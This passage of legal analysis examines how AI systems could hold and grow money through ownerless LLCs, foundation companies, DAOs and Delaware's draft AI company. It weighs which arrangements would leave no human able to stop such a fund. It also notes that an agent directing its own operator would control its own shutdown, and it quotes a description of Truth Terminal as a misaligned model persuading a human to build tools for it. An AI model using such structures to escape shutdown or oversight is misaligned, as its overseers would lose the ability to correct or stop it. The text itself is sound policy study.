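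The children's claim depends on what happens to the founder's right to share in the company's payouts, which the four steps do not cover. An LLC member has a say in running the company and a right to share in any money it pays out. Under the uniform act, a member who withdraws loses the say but keeps the right to payouts, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. A founder who merely withdraws therefore keeps a claim on the company's money, and that claim passes to the founder's heirs.

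Suppose a founder puts $1 million into a company and withdraws. The company grows until it has assets of $5 million and debts of $500,000, and then a court finds that it has dissolved. The creditors receive their $500,000. The next $1 million returns the founder's contribution, and the remaining $3.5 million goes to whoever holds rights to payments from the company. If the founder was the only holder, the founder's heirs get $4.5 million.

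Holders of a majority of these rights can also appoint someone to wind up the company if the last member's legal representative does not. If they appoint no one, any holder can ask a court to step in. During the 90 days before the company dissolves, a majority can agree to admit a new member, who could then take control. An operating agreement that removes the 90-day rule might remove this power too, but a careful founder would have to address it expressly.

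To prevent all this, the founder could give the rights to somebody else or have the operating agreement cancel them. A charity that received them would get the surplus if the company dissolved, and might not want to wait for that, just as the church did not want to wait for Holdeen's income. If the founder cancelled the rights, nobody would be entitled to the surplus. The uniform act does not provide for that case, but in American law property without an owner generally passes to the state, so the state would probably get the surplus.

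The operating agreement can also direct the surplus elsewhere. In Delaware, the rules on dividing what remains after the debts apply "unless otherwise provided" in the agreement. A founder could try to name a second company run by the same software as the recipient, so that the software would still control the money after the first company ended. Creditors would still be paid first, because an agreement cannot take away their rights.

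Bayern adds that a dissolved company continues to exist while somebody winds it up, which can take years, and he thinks software could control that process. The uniform act's comments support him on timing, because they set no fixed deadline and cite an Ohio case in which a dissolved partnership could keep operating under a valuable lease until the lease expired. But a dissolved company may continue its business only for "a reasonable time" and only in order to close it. A fund that kept reinvesting its profits would break that rule, though somebody with standing would have to notice before the rule could be enforced.

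### Companies that own each other

If the law does require a member, Bayern proposes using two LLCs. The founder creates both, gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either one.

Large corporations cannot easily do the same, because corporate law bars a company from voting its own shares through another company it controls. The ban prevents directors from using those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually have no such ban, and Bayern adds that neither company would need to vote anyway.

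Cross-ownership also deals better with the surplus. If A dissolves and the founder has given up all rights to its money, whatever remains after A's debts goes to B. B has then lost its only member and needs another within the time its state allows. It could form a new company, C, and admit it as a member. As long as one company survived, it could keep replacing the other. If both failed together, perhaps because the same software had failed to file both companies' paperwork, A's surplus would belong to B and B's to A, and the statutes provide no way to resolve this.

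Bayern's other fallback leaves human members in place but makes them powerless. He imagines 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum each, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty promise in advance always to vote no, which blocks every change, though eleven would be enough. Four people who all support the project could get a similar result by requiring unanimous consent.

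These members could still ask a court to dissolve the company. Under the uniform act, an agreement cannot remove a member's right to do so on certain grounds, for example when it is no longer practicable to run the company in line with its own agreement. Bayern answers that judges rarely dissolve companies for deadlock, and that the members could sign separate contracts not to seek dissolution. This probably works while the company is small. But if the fund reached $1 billion and the 1,000 members had equal rights to it, each could stand to gain $1 million from dissolution, so the founder would need to give them as little right to the money as possible.

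Bayern uses this example to ask how a court could decide which companies to allow. If a company with 1,000 powerless members is legal, he sees little point in banning one with no members. A legislature could require at least one human with real power over the company, but a court could not easily find that rule in the current statutes.

He also points out that operating agreements are private, so a founder could secretly create a zero-member company and give the state a false name for its member. This is a fair point about how hard a ban would be to enforce, but it doesn't show that the design is lawful, and the deception would give any future challenger a better case.

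### Agents, banks and tax filings

A company without human owners would still need people or other companies to act for it. The Delaware Code requires an authorised person to sign the document that creates an LLC, and the LLC must have a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. The agent can be a company that does this for a fee.

Under the uniform act, the state can dissolve an LLC that is six months late with a fee or a periodic report, or that has had no registered agent for 60 days. The state must first notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem. No operating agreement can remove this power. Software could easily pay fees and file forms, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the fund lasted. If the chance of a serious failure is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one failure over 200 years is about 18 per cent. The act allows reinstatement,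 but someone would have to apply for it.

Lawsuits are another weak point. A company that does not respond to a claim loses by default, so anyone could win a judgment against a company whose software failed to respond. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company. This would give a human some influence over the outcome, and the company would need a way to replace the lawyer every few decades.

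A zero-member LLC is awkward to tax because the federal rules classify an LLC by its number of owners. By default, a single owner reports the profit as its own, and two or more owners count as partners. The rules have no default category for an LLC with no owners, so the founder would be wise to elect corporate tax treatment before leaving. The company would also need to name an individual as its "responsible party" with the tax authority, and to report a replacement when that person left.

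Banks must generally identify who owns or controls a company before opening an account for it. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, treats American and European rules on identifying a company's real owners as partly answering worries about companies run by algorithms. The American law he cites, the Corporate Transparency Act, is now less of an obstacle because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from having to report their owners under the Act. To get around the banking problem, Bayern originally proposed Bitcoin, which a zero-member company could hold without a bank's approval, though it would still need suppliers willing to accept Bitcoin.

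None of this gives a human control of the company. A registered agent who disapproves can resign but cannot redirect the money, and the company can hire another.

### Why the time limits do not apply

The perpetuity limits do not apply to a zero-member LLC because, like any company, it owns its money outright and can exist forever. The closest thing to a future interest is the right to the surplus if the company dissolves, and that right has usually vested because the founder or someone else already holds it. It is less clear whether the limits would apply if the LLC agreement promised the surplus to whoever met some condition in 300 years, but a founder does not need to include such a term.

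If Holdeen had put his money into a valid zero-member company, the Pennsylvania court's test of reasonable accumulation would not have applied. A judge also could not have ordered the company to release money it did not need, which a judge can do with many purpose trusts.

One federal tax discourages companies from hoarding profits. Corporations can owe an extra 20 per cent on profits they keep beyond the reasonable needs of the business, but only if they keep them to help shareholders avoid income tax. A company without shareholders cannot have that purpose, so it would probably escape the tax.

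The lack of owners matters more than the lack of a time limit, because over 200 years some owners would want to take the profits or close the company. Creditors can sue a zero-member LLC if it doesn't pay its debts, regulators can punish it if it breaks the law, and the state can dissolve it if it misses its filings. If it avoids all three and nobody has a right to its surplus, it is hard to identify anyone who could make it stop growing.

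### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

In 2017, Bayern and colleagues compared American law with the law of three other countries. They found broadly similar ways for software to operate through a company, but most of the foreign rules let the founder's agreement decide less than American LLC statutes do.

German lawyers have debated companies without members since 1915, when Max Hachenburg published an article on them. A German limited company, or GmbH, needs at least one member when it is formed but can lose its only member later, for example if the member dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Hachenburg thought the company could then continue indefinitely. Others regard any transaction that produces such a company as void. The prevailing view is that the company can exist for a transitional period and must then dissolve, although scholars disagree about whether the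 dissolution is automatic.

One German argument against permanent memberless companies is that they have nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this argument is much weaker when software can make decisions. A second argument is that founders could use such companies to evade the law of foundations, which are legal persons without owners. Better software does not weaken this second argument, because a founder who wants an ownerless fund in Germany can already create a foundation and accept the supervision that comes with it.

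Swiss and British law also require some human involvement. A Swiss company must have someone resident in Switzerland who can represent it, and every British company must have at least one human director. A director can follow software's advice every day, but they owe duties to the company and cannot lawfully promise never to exercise independent judgment.

### Brensing's pilot

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, is developing a version that keeps a human in charge. In his pilot, an AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, a limited company in Cyprus. A holding company controlled by a human owns and directs the operating company, bears ultimate liability for it, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing chose Cyprus partly because its law allows one company to be the director of another.

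The operating company's articles would commit half its net profit to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible legal recognition of AI systems. It would keep the other half to expand its capabilities and stay in business. The plan sets no limit on the company's size. If it earned 8 per cent a year on its assets, it would grow by 4 per cent a year.

The plan also includes quarterly public reports, yearly outside audits and a list of events that would suspend the AI system's control. A serious security breach or a violation of criminal law would suspend it immediately, and a lasting shortage of revenue would lead to a review. If the companies closed, their remaining assets would go to the purposes stated in their articles.

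Brensing presents the arrangement as a middle path between Bayern's technique and a ban. It is easier to stop than a zero-member LLC, since one person can end it at any time, but the AI system has no security if that person changes their mind. The articles can be changed through a public procedure with outside review, and Brensing describes the penalties for arbitrary changes as reputational damage and possible legal costs. The holding company is the operating company's only owner, so the person most likely to break the commitments also controls the company best placed to enforce them.

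## Ownerless foundations, blockchain companies and the Truth Terminal agent

Some legislatures have written statutes for entities without owners, so a founder who wants one does not have to rely on Bayern's disputed reading of LLC law. The Cayman Islands, a British territory with a large offshore finance industry, introduced such an entity, the foundation company, in 2017. Wyoming has a foundation law and two statutes for organisations that run partly on code.

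### Cayman foundation companies

Under the Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025), a foundation company is a company whose founding document must describe its objects, provide for any surplus if the company is wound up, and forbid dividends to members. If that document allows it, the company can lose all its members and continue with the same powers, as long as it still has at least one supervisor.

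A foundation company can also do without beneficiaries. The Act defines a beneficiary as a person who will or may benefit from the company's work, so an AI system cannot be one. But the company's objects "may, but need not, be beneficial to other persons", so a founder could make the upkeep of a particular model the sole object. By default, a foundation company owes its beneficiaries nothing. A church demanded the income from Holdeen's trusts early, but a church named in a foundation company's constitution could not do so unless the constitution gave it rights.

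The directors run the company and normally owe their duties to it alone. A supervisor is any non-member with an unconditional right to attend and vote at general meetings. A supervisor may have no duty to supervise, and unless the constitution says otherwise, the only supervisor can also be a director. Supervisors can normally demand accounts and sue the directors on the company's behalf, but a supervisor who is also the sole director is unlikely to do either.

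The company must also have a secretary who holds a local licence or permission to manage companies. The secretary stays in office until a qualified replacement takes over. The company may not accept a gift until the secretary confirms that there seems to be no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism. The Act does not require humans to fill any of these roles, and its model constitution provides for directors and supervisors that are corporations.

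The model constitution provides for more supervision than the Act requires. It requires two directors and, after the founder's death, two supervisors who are not directors. The supervisors can inspect the company's books and appoint their own successors. A founder can adopt all, some or none of these provisions.

By default, the company has no duty to pursue its objects, which could surprise a founder who cares about an AI system's upkeep. The duty exists only if the founding document imposes it and provides for someone with standing to enforce it, much like the enforcer of a purpose trust. Without that clause, a supervisor could still sue directors who breached their own duties, but nobody could sue the company merely for failing to maintain the AI system.

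The Act sets no maximum life for the company, and the perpetuity limits do not apply to it, just as they do not apply to other companies. The company cannot pay dividends and need not pay anything else out, so it can reinvest all its income for as long as it exists. Its constitution can restrict voluntary winding-up and can stop members and supervisors, but not creditors, from asking a court to wind the company up.

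If the objects become impossible, unlawful or obsolete, the Cayman court can rewrite the constitution to follow the founder's general intent or, failing that, wind up the company. If it can find no such intent, the surplus goes to charity. The court can also fill vacancies among the directors and supervisors. The company and its supervisors can apply to the court, and so can the secretary unless the constitution prevents it. The founder's children cannot apply unless the constitution gives them a role. The Act does not let the court release money merely because the company has more than its objects need, a power American judges often have over purpose trusts.

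These companies often sit at the top of a larger structure. The *Guide to Cayman Foundation Companies* (2024), by the offshore law firm Conyers, recommends using them as private trust companies, which act as trustee for one family. Families commonly put the shares of a private trust company in a purpose trust so that no relative owns it. A foundation company can exist without shares, so it doesn't need the purpose trust. It could also own the company that runs an AI system, since the model constitution allows it to hold subsidiaries of any kind.

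### Wyoming's foundation

The Wyoming Legislature's *Title 17*, the part of the state's code on business entities, lets an American founder set up a "statutory foundation" without going to the Caribbean, and with even less supervision. The foundation needs a registered agent, a board of at least one director, and an annual report that costs $100 to file. If its purpose is charitable, it must also have a protector, who owes fiduciary duties and may have power to veto some board decisions. For other purposes, both the protector and beneficiaries are optional.

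The founder's heirs cannot change the foundation's purpose or terminate it. If the founder has died and there is no protector, the statute allows only the foundation itself to ask a court for directions. A court can terminate a foundation whose purpose has become unachievable, but the director of a well-funded foundation would have little reason to report this. Court papers about the foundation are normally closed to the public. The state can still cancel the foundation's registration if it fails to pay its fees, ignores a subpoena or files documents that its managers know to be false.

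### Companies that run partly on code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is typically a group of people who own something together and make decisions by voting online instead of appointing managers. It uses smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically when set conditions are met. These programs run on a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers jointly keep.

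Wyoming gave decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) a legal form in 2021. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021) describes it as an LLC that smart contracts can run "in whole or in part". The original law separated member-managed DAOs from "algorithmically managed" ones, which could form only if their smart contracts could be changed later. The legislature dropped this strict division in 2022. According to the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, a DAO can now combine the two kinds of management to any extent.

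Under the current text, the members manage the DAO, either alone or together with smart contracts. Software can therefore do all the daily work, such as collecting income, paying for computing and reinvesting what is left, but it cannot be the only manager. If the code conflicts with the DAO's founding document, the code usually prevails. But every smart contract must be changeable, so a founder cannot lock the rules permanently into software.

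A DAO must have at least one member when it forms, and it dissolves if all its members withdraw. It also dissolves if it "is no longer under the control of at least one natural person". That clause rules out Bayern's alternative of two companies that own each other, since no human would control either. But the DAO chapter does not define control. If someone has the password to change the code but never uses it, a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether that person controls the DAO.

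The DAO must also dissolve if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. This rule would clear away abandoned groups, but an active AI system could probably satisfy it by paying a single server bill each year. Counsel Stack's 2026 copy of *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* still lists both this ground for dissolution and the requirement of human control.

Any "interested party" can ask a court to dissolve the DAO on these grounds, and the court must do so if it finds that one applies. Under the uniform LLC act, only a member can go to court. The founder's heirs would have less to gain than under the uniform act, though, because a member who leaves a DAO loses any right to its money unless its rules say otherwise. A member who leaves an ordinary LLC under the uniform act normally keeps that right.

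Wyoming's law for code-run companies (DAOs) is therefore a worse fit for an ownerless AI fund than the uniform LLC act, at least if Bayern reads that act correctly. But the DAO rules apply only to companies that choose them. A founder who wanted no human in control could form an ordinary LLC and leave "DAO" out of its name.

### An association of at least 100

In 2024 Wyoming created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, a legal form for online groups with a shared nonprofit purpose. An association must have at least 100 members and can run a business. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), it must use its profits for its nonprofit purpose or set them aside for that purpose, and it cannot pay dividends. It can pay reasonable amounts for services, which would include computing. *Section 17-32-114* of the state's code gives it perpetual existence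 unless its own rules set an end date.

Members do not have to run the association. A member is a person who may help choose its administrators or shape its policies, and by default anyone who acquires a voting token qualifies. The definition refers to persons, not humans, so companies could probably make up some or all of the 100 members.

A founder could recruit 100 supporters for an association that maintains an AI system. These supporters would have less reason to break it up than the 1,000 paid members in Bayern's example, because they could not share its profits. But they would still have votes, and could decide that a different model would better serve the association's purpose. Under a change that took effect in July 2026, if membership falls below 100, the group automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, but only if it meets the requirements for one and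 its own rules do not say otherwise, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* (2026) and the act itself.

| Entity | Who it must have | Must it pay out income? | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman foundation company without members | Directors, a supervisor and a licensed secretary | No | A court order, or a voluntary winding-up if the constitution allows one |
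| Wyoming statutory foundation | A director and a registered agent | No | Its own rules, a court finding that its purpose is unachievable, or missed fees |
| Wyoming DAO | A member and a human in control | No | A majority vote, a year of inactivity, or the loss of its members or human control |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | 100 members | No, but it must keep profits for its purpose | Its own rules, a members' vote, or in some cases a fall below 100 members |

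### Truth Terminal's money

People have given money to an AI agent that did not yet have any of these vehicles to hold the funds. The agent, Truth Terminal, is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* Ayrey started with Llama, an openly available model, and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

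In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had been exchanging messages with Truth Terminal, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions. That October somebody created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in response to the bot's posts. The coin's price rose, and some people called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. People also donated tokens of a joke currency called Fartcoin to wallets associated with the bot.

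Truth Terminal could not spend Andreessen's gift. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reports that withdrawals from that wallet needed the approval of both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. Ayrey also decided to sell most of the Fartcoin privately in January 2025, because a sale on the open market could have crashed the price. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens "responsibly". The wallets kept Fartcoin worth more than $7.4 million, which could later pay for the bot's running costs and development, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. That figure is based on the market price, and the need for a private sale suggests that selling the remaining tokens quickly would have raised much less.

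According to *Truth Terminal*, an article in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, the law treated all of this as Ayrey's own property, so he could owe tax on money that donors had meant for a chatbot. His creditors could have claimed the tokens, and his heirs would have inherited them if he had died. To deal with the legal and tax problems, he set up the Truth Terminal Foundation to manage the bot's wallets, intellectual property and governance. A foundation that is a legal person can keep the assets out of Ayrey's estate and away from his creditors, but the people who run it, rather than the bot, control the money.

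Truth Terminal decided what to post, while people created the coin, donated the tokens, held the passwords and negotiated the sale. Ayrey has described the project as a misaligned model persuading a human to build tools for it, and the posts clearly did influence people who had money. But Truth Terminal did not control the money, because any of the people involved could have refused and it had no way to overrule them.

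An AI agent runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and makes ordinary business decisions that Truth Terminal never made. But a firm owns the shop, and nobody regards the takings as the agent's money. If the shop fails to pay a supplier, the supplier can sue the firm. The firm can also replace the agent or close the shop whenever it likes.

### Arresting software like a ship

A court can find the people behind both of these agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent with no such person behind it. The agent earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Then it harms someone, and the victim cannot find anyone responsible.

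Leibo and colleagues suggest giving ownerless agents a form of legal personhood modeled on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies, so the law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. The authorities arrest the ship, and if no owner comes forward to defend the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

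This personhood could be narrow. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up as it needs, so an agent could make contracts and face penalties without having the right to vote. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address, so that a claimant could name it in court.

The gap the proposal is meant to fill is narrower than its example suggests. When the owner dies, the agent's money passes to the owner's heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state, so it still has an owner. A victim could bring a claim against the estate. If the founder had put the agent in a foundation or an LLC, the victim could sue that entity and seize its assets. The proposal would help most when nobody can identify the owner, for example when the agent runs on open-source code from contributors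 around the world.

Software is also harder to seize than a ship. Harbour authorities in Rotterdam can stop a ship from leaving, but an agent may have copies on servers in several countries. A court could order a hosting company to shut down one copy and a bank to freeze an account. Cryptocurrency would be harder to seize if only the software had the password, because the court might have nobody to order to hand it over. An arrested ship can usually be sold for a good price, but a copy of freely available code is worth almost nothing, so the victim's compensation would have to come from the capital, if the court could reach it.

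Even a perfect version of ship arrest would not limit how much an agent could accumulate, because an arrest requires a claimant who has suffered a loss or is owed money.

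## Delaware's draft artificial intelligence company and Argentina's non-human corporation

In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed companies designed for AI managers, unlike the existing legal forms described so far, which a founder would have to adapt for an AI system. Delaware's version, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), would begin as a supervised test. Argentina's proposal is one article in a rewrite of its company law, and President Javier Milei has used it to invite foreign technology firms to move there.

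### How an AIC would work

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and has two main parts. The first sets up a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets selected businesses try something new under supervision and exempts them from some of the usual rules. The second creates the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

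An artificial intelligence company (AIC) is a legal person, separate from its owner, and an AI agent manages it. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions to pursue set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent can commit the company to contracts and spend its money, and it must keep a signed record of every action. The Next Web's headline, *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, slightly overstates the proposal, because the company has the legal identity and owns the assets. The draft counts the agent as a "person" only where it refers to the manager.

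Under the June text, only the company's member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. The agent therefore also has less access to the courts than the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, suggested when he told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. If the member wrongly took the company's money, no one else could sue on the company's behalf.

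An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking, and it need not seek a profit. The company rules would therefore allow an AIC whose purpose is to keep a particular AI system running. The sandbox rules are narrower. An applicant must have an innovation to test with counterparties, and the draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the proposal with the example of Andon Market, the AI-run shop in San Francisco. On a literal reading, that shop could not take part because its customers are people. The drafters may not have intended this, since they also require participants to obey consumer protection law.

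### One member at all times

Bayern's technique would fail with an AIC. The company must have exactly one member, and it dissolves when it has none. Unlike an LLC under the uniform LLC act, it does not get 90 days to find a replacement, and the operating agreement cannot change the rule.

The draft gives every AIC perpetual duration, but one owned directly by a human ends when the owner dies, because membership stops automatically at death. A transfer takes effect only once the state has filed an amendment naming the new member, so the owner's children cannot simply inherit the company. The owner's legal representative may wind it up, and whatever remains after the debts are paid presumably goes to the estate. An AIC would also dissolve if its member went bankrupt, even if the company's own finances were healthy.

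The sandbox accepts only organisations as applicants, and a successful applicant must become the AIC's member. This excludes individual owners, whose death would reliably end the company. An LLC has no natural lifespan, so an AIC that belongs to one could last as long as the LLC does.

### No limit on growth

The draft requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for what it does and pay its debts on time. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or very short-term securities. If the minimum were $100,000 and an AIC owed $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or such securities.

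The draft sets all of these conditions as minimums, with no upper limit. The perpetuity limits do not apply either, for the same reason they do not apply to other companies.

An AIC never has to pay out its profits. The member "may" receive a distribution, and either the member or the AI agent can decide to make one. A member who is an ordinary investor could therefore take the profits each year, as long as enough capital stayed in the company.

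A founder could probably block this. The draft's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change omits the member's right to distributions and power to dissolve the company, so an agreement could apparently remove both. It could also set the conditions for its own amendment, although another provision allows amendments "at any time" without specifying who can make them. No investor would want to own a company on these terms, but a member that existed only to support an AI system might accept them.

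Delaware would treat the AIC as a partnership for state tax, so the member would normally owe any tax due on the profits even if the company kept them all. This would create some pressure for payouts, which the company could relieve by distributing just enough to cover the tax.

### Whether an ownerless entity could be the member

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the member of an artificial intelligence company (AIC) can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, LLC or statutory trust (a registered business trust that is itself a legal person). An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, so two of them cannot own each other. But the draft has no rule about who owns the member.

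| Possible owner | Could it be the AIC's member? | Could it own the AIC's member? |
|---|---|---|
| Another AIC | No | The draft does not forbid it |
| Delaware LLC with no members | Only if it has not dissolved, which is doubtful | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Delaware LLC in a pair that own each other | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose trust | No | Yes, if its trustee holds a Delaware LLC |
| Cayman foundation company without members | No | Yes, through a Delaware LLC |

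A zero-member LLC would be a poor choice as the member of an artificial intelligence company (AIC). If a court found that the LLC had dissolved, it would stop being the AIC's member and the AIC would dissolve too.

A purpose trust looks more secure. A trustee in Delaware could hold all of an ordinary LLC, which could be the AIC's member. The LLC would have an owner, so it would not dissolve, but nobody would be entitled to the profits for personal benefit. The trust could last forever and accumulate without limit.

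Murphy's proposal for an AI trustee relies on a human manager to carry out the software's directions, and that manager may refuse. In an AIC, the agent would be the manager by statute, and no operating agreement could change that. However, the member would choose the agent and could alter its "structure, abilities, and training". A trustee who controlled the member could therefore retrain the system that the trust was meant to support, unless the trust document forbade it.

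### The human representative and the committee

The draft does require some humans. The member must have a living human representative, and the AIC must give the representative's contact details to its registered agent. The registered agent must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs and have a human officer who is generally present at its Delaware office.

These people make the company easier to find and sue, but they do not have to control it. The representative needs no ownership stake, and the draft does not require the representative to supervise the AI agent. The member owes the duties of loyalty and care. An ownerless LLC could hire a clerk to sign its papers and replace any clerk who refused.

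The stronger safeguard is the committee that decides who can enter the sandbox. It has ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice or their deputies, and an applicant needs six votes. The committee must judge whether the applicant understands its innovation and can protect counterparties if the test fails.

The draft does not stop the committee from admitting an applicant without human owners, and the application form need not ask who the ultimate owners are. But the committee can request any information and add its own conditions, and a rejected applicant cannot appeal. The state's Attorney General would very likely ask who stood to gain.

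### Thirty months and an off switch

The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have to finish its test within 24 months of registering. If the governor signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the sandbox would have to start by 1 January 2028. If it started on that date, it would close on 1 July 2030. The whole Act would also expire on 1 July 2030 unless the legislature extended it.

While the programme lasts, this time limit is much stricter than any perpetuity limit. An AIC that earned 8 per cent a year on $1 million would have about $1.17 million when its test ended.

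Applicants must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the AI agent at the end of the test, or sooner if officials suspend it. The Secretary of State can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to think the participant is breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The participant can appeal to the committee but no further.

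An applicant that runs the agent on its own servers can stop the program and cancel its passwords. A promise to do so is less reliable if the applicant takes instructions from the agent, because the agent would then control its own shutdown. Terminating an agent also leaves the model intact, and another copy could be managing a different company the next day.

The draft is less clear about what happens to the money. The participant must wind down the test, but the end of a test is not one of the events that dissolve an AIC. If the participant turned off the agent and kept the company, it would have to run the company itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The draft also has no provision for AICs that still exist when the Act expires.

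Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the state's AI Commission that she wanted to move the AIC rules into ordinary law if AI agents proved useful and responsible, Spotlight Delaware reports. The committee, the 24-month deadline and the promise to terminate the agent are in the sandbox part of the bill, while perpetual duration, optional distributions and the open list of members are in the company part. If legislators later made only the company part permanent, a founder could put a purpose trust behind an AIC without seeking a committee's approval.

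### The case for a new legal form

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC*, argue that AI agents will run businesses whether or not a legislature approves. John Nay, the founder of the company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that several states have no clear rule preventing an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect that if the United States offers no suitable legal form, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that courts cannot reach. A victim can at least sue a company that has a name, a registered agent, a log of its actions and some capital.

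They also point out that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation met opposition when they were new, and that businesses later adopted both widely. The sandbox would let legislators see how AICs behave before making the legal form permanent. Participants would have to tell every counterparty that the company is a test and that the state does not endorse it, and explain how to complain.

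A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, broke the law or acted outside its stated purpose. Nobody has an equally clear way to dissolve a zero-member LLC. Great wealth is not a listed ground for dissolving an AIC, but the list is not exhaustive and a judge could accept other grounds.

The argument about offshore activity is weaker. A founder who wants no human owner can already use a Cayman foundation company or try Bayern's technique, and the AIC would not close either route. It would attract businesses that want its liability protection and are willing to be supervised, which are probably the ones regulators worry about least.

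Both writers also have a stake in the outcome. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, screen the applications or choose who did, and set the minimum capital. Her state would also earn money if the framework succeeded. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees from more than 2 million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and she told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues. The same competition between states for charters drove them to abolish the rule against perpetuities.

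### Who pays when the agent does harm

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the plan. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica article, Comer argued that the AIC would help human owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. He also feared that opaque interests were using state AI initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, legal scholars also raise the question of liability.

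The AIC's main attraction is protection from liability. Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC to an ordinary LLC, which people form so that they are not automatically liable for its debts. Under the draft, the member of an adequately capitalised AIC is not liable for the agent's acts merely because the member owns the company or uses it as an instrument.

Despite this protection, a member is liable for using the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of law, and the draft's definition of "willful" covers people who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. A member is also liable for letting the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside its purpose. Other law can still make members liable for their own conduct, so a member who carelessly put a dangerous agent in charge could face a claim. The draft presumes that the agent intended every reasonably foreseeable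 consequence of its acts, so the company cannot escape liability by arguing that software has no intentions.

Another provision could undo most of the protection. The member must keep adding money to the company "as necessary" to keep it adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC has $1 million in assets and no debts, the minimum capital is $100,000, and its agent causes an accident for which a court awards $5 million. The company's assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum, or $5.1 million, so the member would have to contribute just over $4.1 million, in effect paying most of the award. Yet the clause that protects members covers liability "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails, so the drafters should settle the point before anyone introduces the bill.

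If the duty to contribute prevails, Comer's objection is much weaker when the member is rich, but just as strong when the member is an LLC with no assets. The draft requires an applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but not to keep money in reserve afterwards.

Most records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn identifies this exemption as the proposal's main transparency problem.

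A resolution asked the AI Commission to produce legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News, but the draft bill did not appear until June. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, and Clark (2026) still treated it as a proposal in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* on 1 December. Legislators do not expect to consider it before 2027. Because the bill imposes a new tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

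### Capital rules when companies are cheap

A minimum capital rule assumes that forming a company takes some effort. An operator could use software to form and run hundreds of companies, obeying the rule for each one while defeating the rule's purpose.

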